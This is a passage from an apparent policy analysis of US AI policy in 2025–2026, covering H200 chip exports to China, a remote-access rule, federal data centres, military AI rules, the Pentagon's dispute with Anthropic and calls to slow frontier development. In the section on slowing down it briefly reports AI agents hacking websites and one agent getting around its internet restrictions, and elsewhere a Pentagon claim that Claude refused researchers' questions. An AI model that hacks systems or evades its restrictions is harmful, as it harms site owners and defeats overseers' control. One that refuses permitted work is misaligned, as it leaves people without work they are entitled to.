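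The government also traded an export control for something unrelated to AI. In September 2025 it extended its blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms. In November it suspended this rule for a year, and in exchange China suspended new restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals used in many electronic products, according to Squire Patton Boggs. The US can thus use its lead to gain concessions as well as time. This may have been a good trade, because rare earths matter a great deal to American industry, but neither side's concession concerned AI safety.

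Trump went further in December 2025, when he agreed to sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials replaced their presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* and two law firms, Baker McKenzie and Fenwick, describe the main conditions:

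- Exports must not reduce the supply for American customers.
- China and Macau may receive at most half as many of the chips as American customers do.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
- Buyers must screen their own customers, and no one may use the chips for military purposes or for weapons of mass destruction.
- Buyers must not pass on models trained with the chips to users they have not disclosed to the US government.

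The government's share rose to 25%. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so officials collect the money as an import duty when the chips pass through the United States for testing.

The supply limit lets Chinese customers buy up to half as many of these chips as American customers buy. That preserves an American lead in computing power, especially since American companies can also buy newer chips. The conditions restrict who uses the chips and for what, but they don't address the safety of the resulting models. Washington could have asked Chinese buyers to let evaluators test the models they trained on H200s, or to publish their own safety tests. Beijing might have refused, but it was already delaying the purchases.

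Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reported that Kessler had shared his proposed conditions with Nvidia, which then asked Alibaba, ByteDance and possibly other Chinese companies for comments. The report was based on a congressional committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's general counsel. It is unclear whether the department changed anything as a result.

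### What had reached China by late 2026

China received far fewer AI chips than the US approved for sale. Records released by a House committee on 19 November mark the chips "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), which covered the same records, noted that all four of the Chinese companies highlighted were on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed firms.

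| Date | Reported position |
| --- | --- |
| May 2026 | The Commerce Department had cleared ten companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, and Nvidia had delivered none |
| 14 July 2026 | Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had shipped |
| August 2026 | ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 |
| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family to Chinese customers |
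| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them, with about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong |

The entries for May and July come from Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* and Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). The August figures are from Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, and the last two entries are from Financial Express.

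Nvidia has not published how many chips it sold for the $2.4 billion. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the total would be about 80,000 chips, at most a tenth of the number approved. Some may have gone to Hong Kong rather than the mainland. Nvidia did not explain why it stopped.

Beijing did more than Washington to limit Chinese purchases of H200 chips. Its planning agency must approve every purchase, and it directed buyers to keep most of their chips in Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware calculated that 500,000 H200s would need about 625 megawatts of power, more than the 581 megawatts of all the city's data centres combined. Beijing reportedly also worried that the chips had hidden weaknesses, because they passed through the United States on the way to China.

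If the 25% duty had applied to the full $2.4 billion, it would have raised $600 million, 60 times what Congress allowed the AI Safety Institute in its first year. The duty goes into general federal revenue. Spending a small part of it on testing would have been an easy way to use the lead in chips to fund safety work, but officials announced no plan to do so.

### Dependence on American chips, or a lead given away

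Supporters argue that the sales keep China dependent on American technology. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia's chips has less reason to buy Huawei's, so Huawei earns less and improves more slowly. The Chinese company's engineers also keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, which makes switching later expensive. Nvidia can spend the revenue on research, and the US government can threaten to cut off supplies. Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. In January 2026 Kessler defended the H200 policy as a way to "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

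Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reported that officials seemed to think selling the H200 to China could slow the country's progress towards independence without giving up the American lead in performance. They held back Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin designs. On this view, allowing H200 sales protects the lead better than blocking all sales would.

Opponents reply that computing power is what Chinese developers lack most. At 40% of their maximum speed, 600,000 H200s perform about 2.4 × 10^20 operations per second. In principle, they could finish a training run at the threshold of Biden's 2023 order in just under five days, and one the size of Grok 3's in less than three weeks. The 20,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent had received by August would need nearly five months for the smaller run. Approving the rest would therefore add far more computing power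 than the deliveries so far.

The disagreement depends largely on whether American chips replace Chinese ones or add to them. Suppose a developer wants 100,000 chips and Huawei can supply only 40,000. If the developer buys the other 60,000 from Nvidia, Huawei loses no sales and the developer has far more computing power. If Huawei could supply all 100,000, Nvidia's sale would take business from Huawei, as the supporters hope. Huawei's chips were improving in 2026, but Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese laboratories probably still trained their frontier models on Nvidia hardware, and that DeepSeek had failed to train a model on Huawei's. In the short run, then, many of the American chips would add to China's total.

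Beijing would have little reason to restrict H200s if it did not think they would hurt Chinese chipmakers, which supports one argument for selling them. But its restrictions undermine the argument that sales would make China dependent on American chips, because Washington cannot create that dependence simply by issuing licences if Beijing can refuse the chips. The American reversals over the H20 also gave Chinese companies a good reason not to rely on supplies that could be cut off within weeks.

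By December 2026 opposition to the sales had grown in both parties. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted that people were smuggling computers with his company's chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the rules (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said that Nvidia had "endangered America's lead in the AI race" (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026).

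Kessler and Moolenaar disagreed about how to protect the lead, but both treated it as valuable in itself. A supporter of stricter controls could also have argued that if China had fewer chips, American developers could test their models for longer. That argument would have given safety advocates a reason to care about chip smuggling and China hawks a reason to accept some testing.

### Closing remote access

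A Chinese developer can train a model on chips it does not own by renting computing power over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that such arrangements supplied 24% of China's AI computing power.

The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos. Exporters also need licences for advanced chips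 going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the chips are for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

The threshold is low, at about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. At 40% of their maximum speed, 750 H200s would take more than ten years to train a model that requires 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers projects much smaller than frontier training, including running existing models day to day.

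The rule could gain a useful amount of time if officials enforce it. Suppose China's computing power doubles every year and the rule removes 24% of it. The time China needs to get back to where it was is:

log₂(1 ÷ 0.76) ≈ 0.4 years, or just under five months

The lead in model performance would probably grow by less, since Chinese developers can also improve their methods, copy American models or smuggle more chips. Even so, the government's 30-day test under the June 2026 order would take only about a fifth of the time gained. If the rule lengthened the lead in models by one month, that could offset the test's 30 days.

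In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), Bureau of Industry and Security officials called the United States the "global leader" and said the rule would stop others from getting around existing restrictions. They promised to promote American technology abroad but did not mention using any time gained for safety. Mint noted that some of the chips Chinese customers give up may go to American companies instead, which would help those companies move faster.

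The rule also formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule, including its control on exports of model weights. Trump's officials had already shown with Anthropic's Fable 5 that they could restrict a model by other means. But under a standing rule, companies would have known in advance which models were too sensitive to export without a licence.

Much depends on enforcement. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry at Tufts University, thought even half-hearted enforcement would produce "a pretty big shift". The United States was sending more export-control officers to its embassies. But operators may struggle to tell who ultimately owns a customer, and developers that lose access to rented chips have more reason to smuggle chips.

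### Data centres on federal land

Biden and Trump both wanted more data centres in the United States, but only Biden set conditions on the models developers would build in them. On 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, Biden signed Executive Order 14141. He told the Defense and Energy Departments each to find at least three sites that private companies could lease for frontier AI data centres. The companies would pay for construction, and the sites were meant to be fully operational by the end of 2027.

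Trump left the order in place for six months, then revoked it on 23 July 2025 with Executive Order 14318. This was one of three orders he signed to accompany the Action Plan, which had a pillar on infrastructure.

| Subject | Executive Order 14141 (Biden) | Executive Order 14318 (Trump) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main help for developers | Leases of federal land, with faster permits | Faster permits, financial support and access to federal land |
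| Energy | New clean power to match what the data centre uses | Gas, coal, nuclear and other constant sources |
| Security | Standards for computer, physical and supply-chain security | No special standard for protecting models |
| Dangerous capabilities | Evaluation of the national security implications of models developed on the sites | No evaluation |

Biden's order would have offered developers federal land if they accepted security and evaluation conditions. This required no new power over private companies, because the government can set conditions for using its own land. It also avoided the main objection to testing, because the deal helped developers build sooner, even though it gave them some extra work. But a company that disliked the conditions could build on private land, as most developers were already doing. No data centre opened under the order before Trump revoked it, so the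 conditions never applied to a model.

Trump continued the use of federal land for data centres. The day after he signed his order, the Energy Department named four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. Unlike the previous order, his did not require developers to evaluate their models.

A data centre can qualify for help under Trump's order if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power. By Tom's Hardware's figures for the H200, 100 megawatts would run about 80,000 chips, leaving out cooling. At 40% of their maximum speed, those chips could train a model at the 10^26 threshold in about 36 days. A data centre of the minimum size could therefore train several frontier models a year, by the standard of Biden's 2023 order, with government help and no duty to have them tested.

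The Action Plan proposed one use of American computing power that might help AI safety. Under the plan, technology companies would give more researchers access to their computers and models through a national programme, according to AGORA. Academics who study how models work often cannot afford the computing power they need. But the proposal covered AI research in general and reserved nothing for safety research.

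The government could have struck a better bargain by offering developers faster permits in exchange for model testing. If its help let a developer open a data centre a year early, and a model trained there then underwent a 30-day test, the developer would still be about 11 months ahead. Opponents could not easily argue that such testing would lose America its lead. Biden's order came close to this exchange for the few companies that might have leased federal land. Trump offered help to many more projects but asked for no testing in return.

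## Military and intelligence use of AI

The government could limit its own use of AI without a company's consent or a new law. In 2024, Biden's officials banned some military and intelligence uses and told agencies to test other uses first. Trump cancelled those rules in June 2026. By then, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over two limits the company wanted to keep.

### Readiness by 2025

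The 2021 commission wanted the armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025, meaning that troops would have basic digital skills and the networks and software to use AI routinely in training, exercises and operations. This goal did not include a measure of how reliable the AI systems were. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research.

The commission counted on testing AI systems throughout their life cycle to make them reliable. It also asked the Pentagon to share testing tools more widely and to change how it writes requirements. Officials can specify a tank's performance years in advance, but an AI system may behave differently each time engineers retrain it.

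By 2026 the Pentagon had more than 300 AI projects, but their safeguards were uneven. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials working on ten of them, including systems that identify targets and process surveillance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. The office that helps teach staff the principles had filled only three of its ten authorized posts, and GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

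Ten projects are too few to support conclusions about 300, and some were at an early stage. But the commission had specifically asked for systems to be tested while in use, and nearly a third of these officials could not say whether their system would be tested this way.

### The 2024 framework

The Biden White House published its limits on AI use in the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), on the same day as the 2024 memorandum. The framework covered AI in national security systems, broadly the computers the government uses for intelligence, secret codes, military command and weapons. It applied to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and several other departments. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* lists three categories of regulated use: prohibited uses, high-impact uses and uses that affect federal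 staff.

The table lists the prohibited uses, with a rough judgement of whether each ban added to existing law or policy and what its drawbacks were likely to be.

| Agencies could not use AI to | Already law or policy? | Likely cost in capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Track people solely for exercising constitutional rights | Mostly | Very little |
| Unlawfully suppress free speech or access to a lawyer | Yes, by definition | None |
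| Unlawfully disadvantage people for traits such as race, sex or religion | Yes, by definition | None |
| Detect emotions without a lawful and justified reason | No | Some, for example in screening travellers, though the exception is wide |
| Infer religion, politics or sexual orientation from biometrics alone | No | Little, because such guesses are unreliable |
| Estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight | Partly, since the laws of war require care in planning attacks | Time for tests and training |
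| Make final decisions on immigration status | Mostly, since the law gives these decisions to officials | Staff time |
| Issue intelligence reports based solely on AI without a warning | Partly, since analysts already had to describe their sources | Almost none |
| Remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes, as policy since 2022 | Possibly a faster response to an attack |

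The wording left agencies some leeway. The bans applied only to uses with the "intent or purpose" of doing these things, so an agency that did one by accident would not have broken the rule. An agency could also argue that it was not tracking a protester "solely" for protesting if it had also used the person's travel records.

A use counted as high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger national security, safety or rights. Agencies had to presume that several uses were high-impact, such as identifying people in real time for military or police action using only biometrics, labelling someone a suspected terrorist, and running malicious software that could spread without human oversight.

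A separate Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, governs autonomy in weapons. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every strike. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

### One system, step by step

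Suppose a military intelligence agency wanted an AI system that would read phone and travel records and flag likely members of a terrorist group, so that officials could decide whom to detain. Under the framework, the agency would have gone through these steps:

1. **Scope.** The system is part of a national security system, so the framework applies. It would not apply to basic research or to a trial solely to decide whether to buy a product.
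2. **Prohibited uses.** The agency checks what the system relies on. It may not flag Americans solely for attending a political meeting, but it may use their calls to known members of the group.
3. **High-impact uses.** The system labels people as suspected terrorists and affects their liberty, so the agency must presume it is high-impact.
4. **Assessment.** The agency writes down the system's purpose, why AI is better than the alternatives, how it might fail, and where its data comes from. If the benefits do not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency should not use it.
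5. **Testing.** The agency tests the system in a realistic setting. Where practicable, a reviewer who did not help develop it makes a separate evaluation.
6. **People.** The agency trains the operators, guards against their trusting the machine too much, checks for bias, and makes someone accountable for decisions.
7. **Use.** The agency keeps monitoring the system and lists it in an annual inventory for the president's national security adviser.

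The realistic test could change the agency's mind. Suppose the records cover a million people, of whom 100 belong to the group. The system flags 90% of members and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

- Members flagged: 0.9 × 100 = 90
- Others flagged: 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one in 100 of the people flagged would be a member. If the agency had instead tested the system on equal numbers of members and non-members, 99% of its flags would have been correct, and the system would have looked ready to use. After the realistic test, the agency could still use the flags as leads for analysts but not as a basis for detention. Checking them all would take five analysts about a year at an hour per name.

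If the agency expected an attack within days, its Chief AI Officer could waive one or more of these safeguards. The officer had to find in writing that following the safeguard would increase risks to safety, privacy or civil liberties, gravely damage national security, or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A waiver lasted up to a year and could be renewed. The officer had to tell the agency's leaders immediately and the national security adviser within three days. Waivers covered only the safeguards for high-impact uses and uses affecting staff, so they could not permit a prohibited use.

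### Too weak or too slow

The American Civil Liberties Union objected in October 2024 that the policy left national security agencies to police themselves. This was largely true, since the Chief AI Officer, whose job included promoting AI and removing barriers to its use, also granted waivers and could act as the independent reviewer of a system.

The framework included some checks on these officers. They could not delegate the power to grant waivers, and departments had to publish the number of waivers each year. Each agency also needed officials to oversee privacy, civil liberties and safety. These officials had direct access to the agency's leadership, though they worked for the agency they oversaw. They would investigate misuse and report on their work at least once a year, in public as far as secrecy allowed.

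Biden's officials also considered slow adoption a danger. In the 2024 memorandum, the administration wrote that national security leadership in AI would require "deliberate and meaningful changes" to how the government was organised, and that agencies could not confine AI to a "single institutional silo". Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that the framework directed agencies to expand their use of the most advanced systems and prohibited some uses. Clear rules can speed adoption, because officials who know what is allowed have less reason to wait.

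Trump's officials thought the framework's rules were slowing adoption, but his June 2026 memorandum gives no example of a system that the rules had delayed. Agencies had until 22 April 2025 to begin following the framework's safeguards for high-impact uses, so any delay from those safeguards would mostly have occurred under Trump.

Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* found "more continuity than change" between Biden's and Trump's policies. Michael Horowitz had worked on emerging technology policy at Biden's Pentagon and helped make the earlier policy, so he had some reason to see its influence in the new one. But both presidents did require testing and hold commanders responsible for how their forces use AI.

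### The Pentagon's 2026 strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out a much bolder approach in a January 2026 strategy memo, while Biden's framework was still formally in effect. He said the department would become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", KJZZ reported. He also told the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend.

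The strategy aimed to make the newest commercial models available within 30 days of their public release. That would leave little time to fully assess a high-impact use, but the Pentagon could give staff a new model for routine work by then and assess it separately before using it to choose targets.

Hegseth's ranking of the two risks is more helpful to an official facing a hard choice than Biden's promise of both speed and safety, but it is harder to defend as a general rule because the balance of risks depends on the task. An unreliable model wastes some time when used to draft routine letters, but can cause the wrong people to be killed when used to select targets.

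Rules from the Pentagon's chief information officer that took effect on 8 September 2026 required a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to software functions critical to safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's strategy also called for AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". This conflicted with Anthropic's terms, which did not let the government use its Claude models for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

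Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a human. He also said that the law had not kept up with AI surveillance. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and AI could combine them into a detailed profile of almost anyone. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI for either purpose, but that no company should dictate how the military made operational decisions.

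If both sides meant what they said, Anthropic's limits would not have prevented anything the Pentagon planned to do. They were arguing mainly about who should set the limits. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, described the unresolved question as whether the laboratory, the executive branch, the courts or Congress should set them, and he preferred Congress.

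Pentagon officials also feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a battle. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon told the court that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms of use. That risk is a good reason not to depend on Claude, but the Pentagon could have dealt with it by ending the contract and using another supplier.

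Instead, on 3 March Hegseth barred Anthropic from the department's supply chain under two laws. Anthropic sued, claiming that the government was retaliating against it for its views. The cases have so far produced different results:

- **The defence procurement law.** In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled the exclusion unlawful. She wrote that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to an ABC News story republished by Formosa Deportiva.
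- **The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.** On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

The rulings do not directly contradict each other. The procurement law applies only to suppliers with a bad motive, and the appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic had none. But the majority read the 2018 law as covering any supplier whose product might reasonably be a risk. The majority said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent.

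Henderson's reading would better protect companies that are open about their limits. Secret sabotage by a supplier is dangerous because the buyer does not know about it, whereas the Pentagon knew Anthropic's terms and could plan around them. But the majority reviewed only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and it gave him extra latitude on national security.

For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. Other federal agencies can still use them. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

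Supporters of Anthropic and the Pentagon then joined the dispute. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials argued that Anthropic's position strengthened America's edge in AI, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Their argument resembles the 2021 commission's claim that trust helps a country lead. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) described a brief from a Trump-aligned group that used Anthropic's warnings about frontier AI against the company.

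The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

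### The memorandum of June 2026

Trump's June 2026 memorandum extended the Pentagon's position to every national security agency. It required agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company could disable an AI system they depended on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies also had to end contracts with companies that repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, though a waiver could let an agency keep such a supplier for up to a year if national security required it. Under Biden, waivers had instead exempted agencies from safeguards.

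The memorandum also rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", which included the framework and its list of prohibited uses. Trump instead banned the use of AI for censorship, ideological bias, and "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The ban on unlawful surveillance adds nothing to existing law, so it does not address Amodei's worry about records the government can legally buy.

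EPIC criticised the White House national security memorandum on AI, but Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours AI regulation, called it a meaningful step towards modernising defence and intelligence agencies (Rocco, *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*).

Trump gave officials until 3 September to issue a new policy on governing AI in national security systems and an updated Directive 3000.09. The administration does not appear to have published either by early December, so outsiders cannot yet tell how much of Biden's framework will return in the new documents.

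Small Wars Journal suggested that the new directive might relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk systems while keeping human control over lethal ones. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the existing definitions because there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons". The definition determines which weapons receive senior review, so officials could reduce the number reviewed by narrowing it, without changing the review itself.

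On 30 September Hegseth announced that the Pentagon was creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, saying that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The war in Ukraine strongly supports his case, as drones there cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties and keep Ukrainian crews out of danger.

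The command does not exist yet. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reported that officials have until 1 October 2027 to prepare for it, and that its four-star commander would need Senate approval. An internal memo has since set earlier deadlines for planning it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

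A Senate bill would create a similar command with authority over its own operational tests. This could speed up testing, but commanders under pressure to deliver drones would help decide whether the drones were ready. The Pentagon has an independent testing office to avoid that conflict, but Hegseth cut its staff by about half in 2025.

### What the limits cost

The main burden of Biden's framework was its assessments and tests, which took up time and skilled staff. But some of this work also improved performance. In the example of the terrorist-flagging system, a realistic test would have stopped the agency from acting on about 10,000 false alarms. An army that skips such tests gets its systems sooner, but they may be less useful.

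Both of Anthropic's limits went beyond existing law. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons after review, and some large-scale surveillance of Americans with purchased data is legal. The limit on weapons could put the United States at a disadvantage if models become reliable enough to fight without human control and an enemy uses them first. In 2026, however, the more obvious loss was one of the country's leading models, which the Pentagon gave up because it would not accept the limits. Horowitz asked how the United States would benefit from losing a top company's talent and technology. The Pentagon's best answer is that a slightly weaker model that always follows lawful orders may be more useful in a war than a better one that might refuse.

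Biden's framework is the clearest case between 2021 and 2026 of officials accepting binding limits while claiming to lead in AI. They slowed some of the government's own uses of AI to reduce risk. But they justified this by citing public trust, lawful conduct and democratic values, which would matter just as much to a country that was behind. The framework restricted how agencies used AI, not how quickly companies developed it, so it posed little threat to the American lead in models.

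## Requests to slow down and talks with China

In 2026 some of the people who build frontier models asked for slower development from a president who said the country was well ahead. If officials saw the American lead in models as extra time to work on safety, this was their best chance to use some of it.

### What the developers wanted

In July 2026 employees of leading AI developers called for a slower pace in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay with a similar title, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he asked for "an extra year or two". He proposed:

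- outside evaluators who would work inside AI companies;
- coordination between developers on how fast they move;
- cooperation between governments.

Anthropic promised to admit the evaluators whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed to match that promise, and Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join them. On 15 September he implied that the industry had no need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

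The requests came amid a series of incidents with agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Besides breaking into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's agents hacked other sites, including an Australian government portal, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI paused work in which its most capable models used software tools and shelved a release planned for October.

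These pauses show that a company can slow down without anyone's permission. But a company that does so alone may fall behind an American competitor long before a Chinese one catches up. If the best American developer is one month ahead of the second-best, a two-week pause uses up half of that lead, but only about 6% of an eight-month national lead over China.

The companies could agree to slow down together, but competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, and any company that stayed out would gain from the agreement. The government could permit such an agreement or impose the same limits on every company, and only the government could negotiate with Beijing.

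The requests may also have been self-interested. A general slowdown makes it harder for competitors to overtake the leading companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both near the front. This is a good reason to examine their proposals carefully, but the companies had also made sacrifices by delaying training and shelving a product.

Amodei asked for far more time than any test described so far would take. A year is longer than the eight months by which CAISI thought China trailed in May 2026, and two years is longer than any gap between American and Chinese models that Epoch AI has measured. A delay that long by the United States alone would use up its lead, so cooperation between governments was an essential part of the proposal.

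### What Trump answered

By 14 September Trump had replied that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". When the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington later that month, Trump said of AI regulation that he would "leave it exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail, according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). Prosecutors can punish someone who misuses a model, but they mostly act after the harm, so relying on them did not address the request for more time beforehand.

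On 26 September Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later, on the day he signed the voluntary accord with six companies, he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

Trump's position in October was much the same. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2 October 2026) described him as turning down such cooperation despite the progress he had made with Xi a week earlier. When he announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, he said one of its aims was to maintain American leadership.

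Trump gave his fullest answer on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, China. He told the other leaders that the United States was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence" and did not want to destroy the technology's potential, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology.

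The next day, back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" on AI. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails would be, when negotiators would write them or how they would apply.

The two statements are not quite contradictory, because someone can oppose rules made by a large international body and still accept a limit that binds only the two leading countries. A limit that China shares also avoids Trump's usual objection that regulation slows American companies but not Chinese ones. If Trump meant what he announced, it was the largest change in his position since he took office. But the announcement followed two months of refusals and had so little content that it is too early to call it a decision to slow down.

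### Congress and the midterm elections

Some members of Congress wanted to go much further than Amodei. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving", in which he doubted that people could keep control of systems a thousand times more capable than themselves. VOA reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, shared the essay and wrote that Congress should "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban artificial superintelligence. She used the term for machines that surpass people, not as the official name for AI in general.

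In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres, partly so that democratic institutions could catch up with the technology. A moratorium would slow AI developers by limiting the computing power they can use. Officials can see a building site more easily than a training run, which is a practical advantage, but a moratorium would also hold back hospitals and businesses that want to run existing models.

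Not everyone in Congress shares the views of Ansari and Sanders. The FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill, would not set a pace for development. Ansari wrote that action "can't wait until 2027", but the Democratic majorities elected on 3 November don't take their seats until January 2027, and they are too small to override a veto.

The elections did change the politics around Trump. KJZZ reported that voters in both parties had shown they opposed unlimited growth in data centres. On 20 November, Trump advised communities to make the companies pay rather than turn them away. He had also just replaced the national cyber director after a growing number of technology outages. Any of these pressures, or his meeting with Xi, might explain why he began to talk about guardrails that month.

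Wu Xinbo, an international relations scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, thought the Republican losses had not changed Trump's basic approach to China, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Trump's domestic policy on frontier models was also the same in early December as before the vote. Testing was still voluntary, and developers had no new federal duties.

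### Talks under Biden

Biden's officials dealt with China on AI both in large international meetings and in private. In November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris attended the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which they recognised that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to cooperate on the risks. They did not agree to limit or delay any model.

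Later that month, Biden and Xi met in California and agreed that their governments should talk about AI. Officials from both countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and the White House called the talks candid and constructive. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was president.

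Biden and Xi reached a more specific understanding in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The 2021 commission had recommended almost exactly this promise, even though nobody could verify it.

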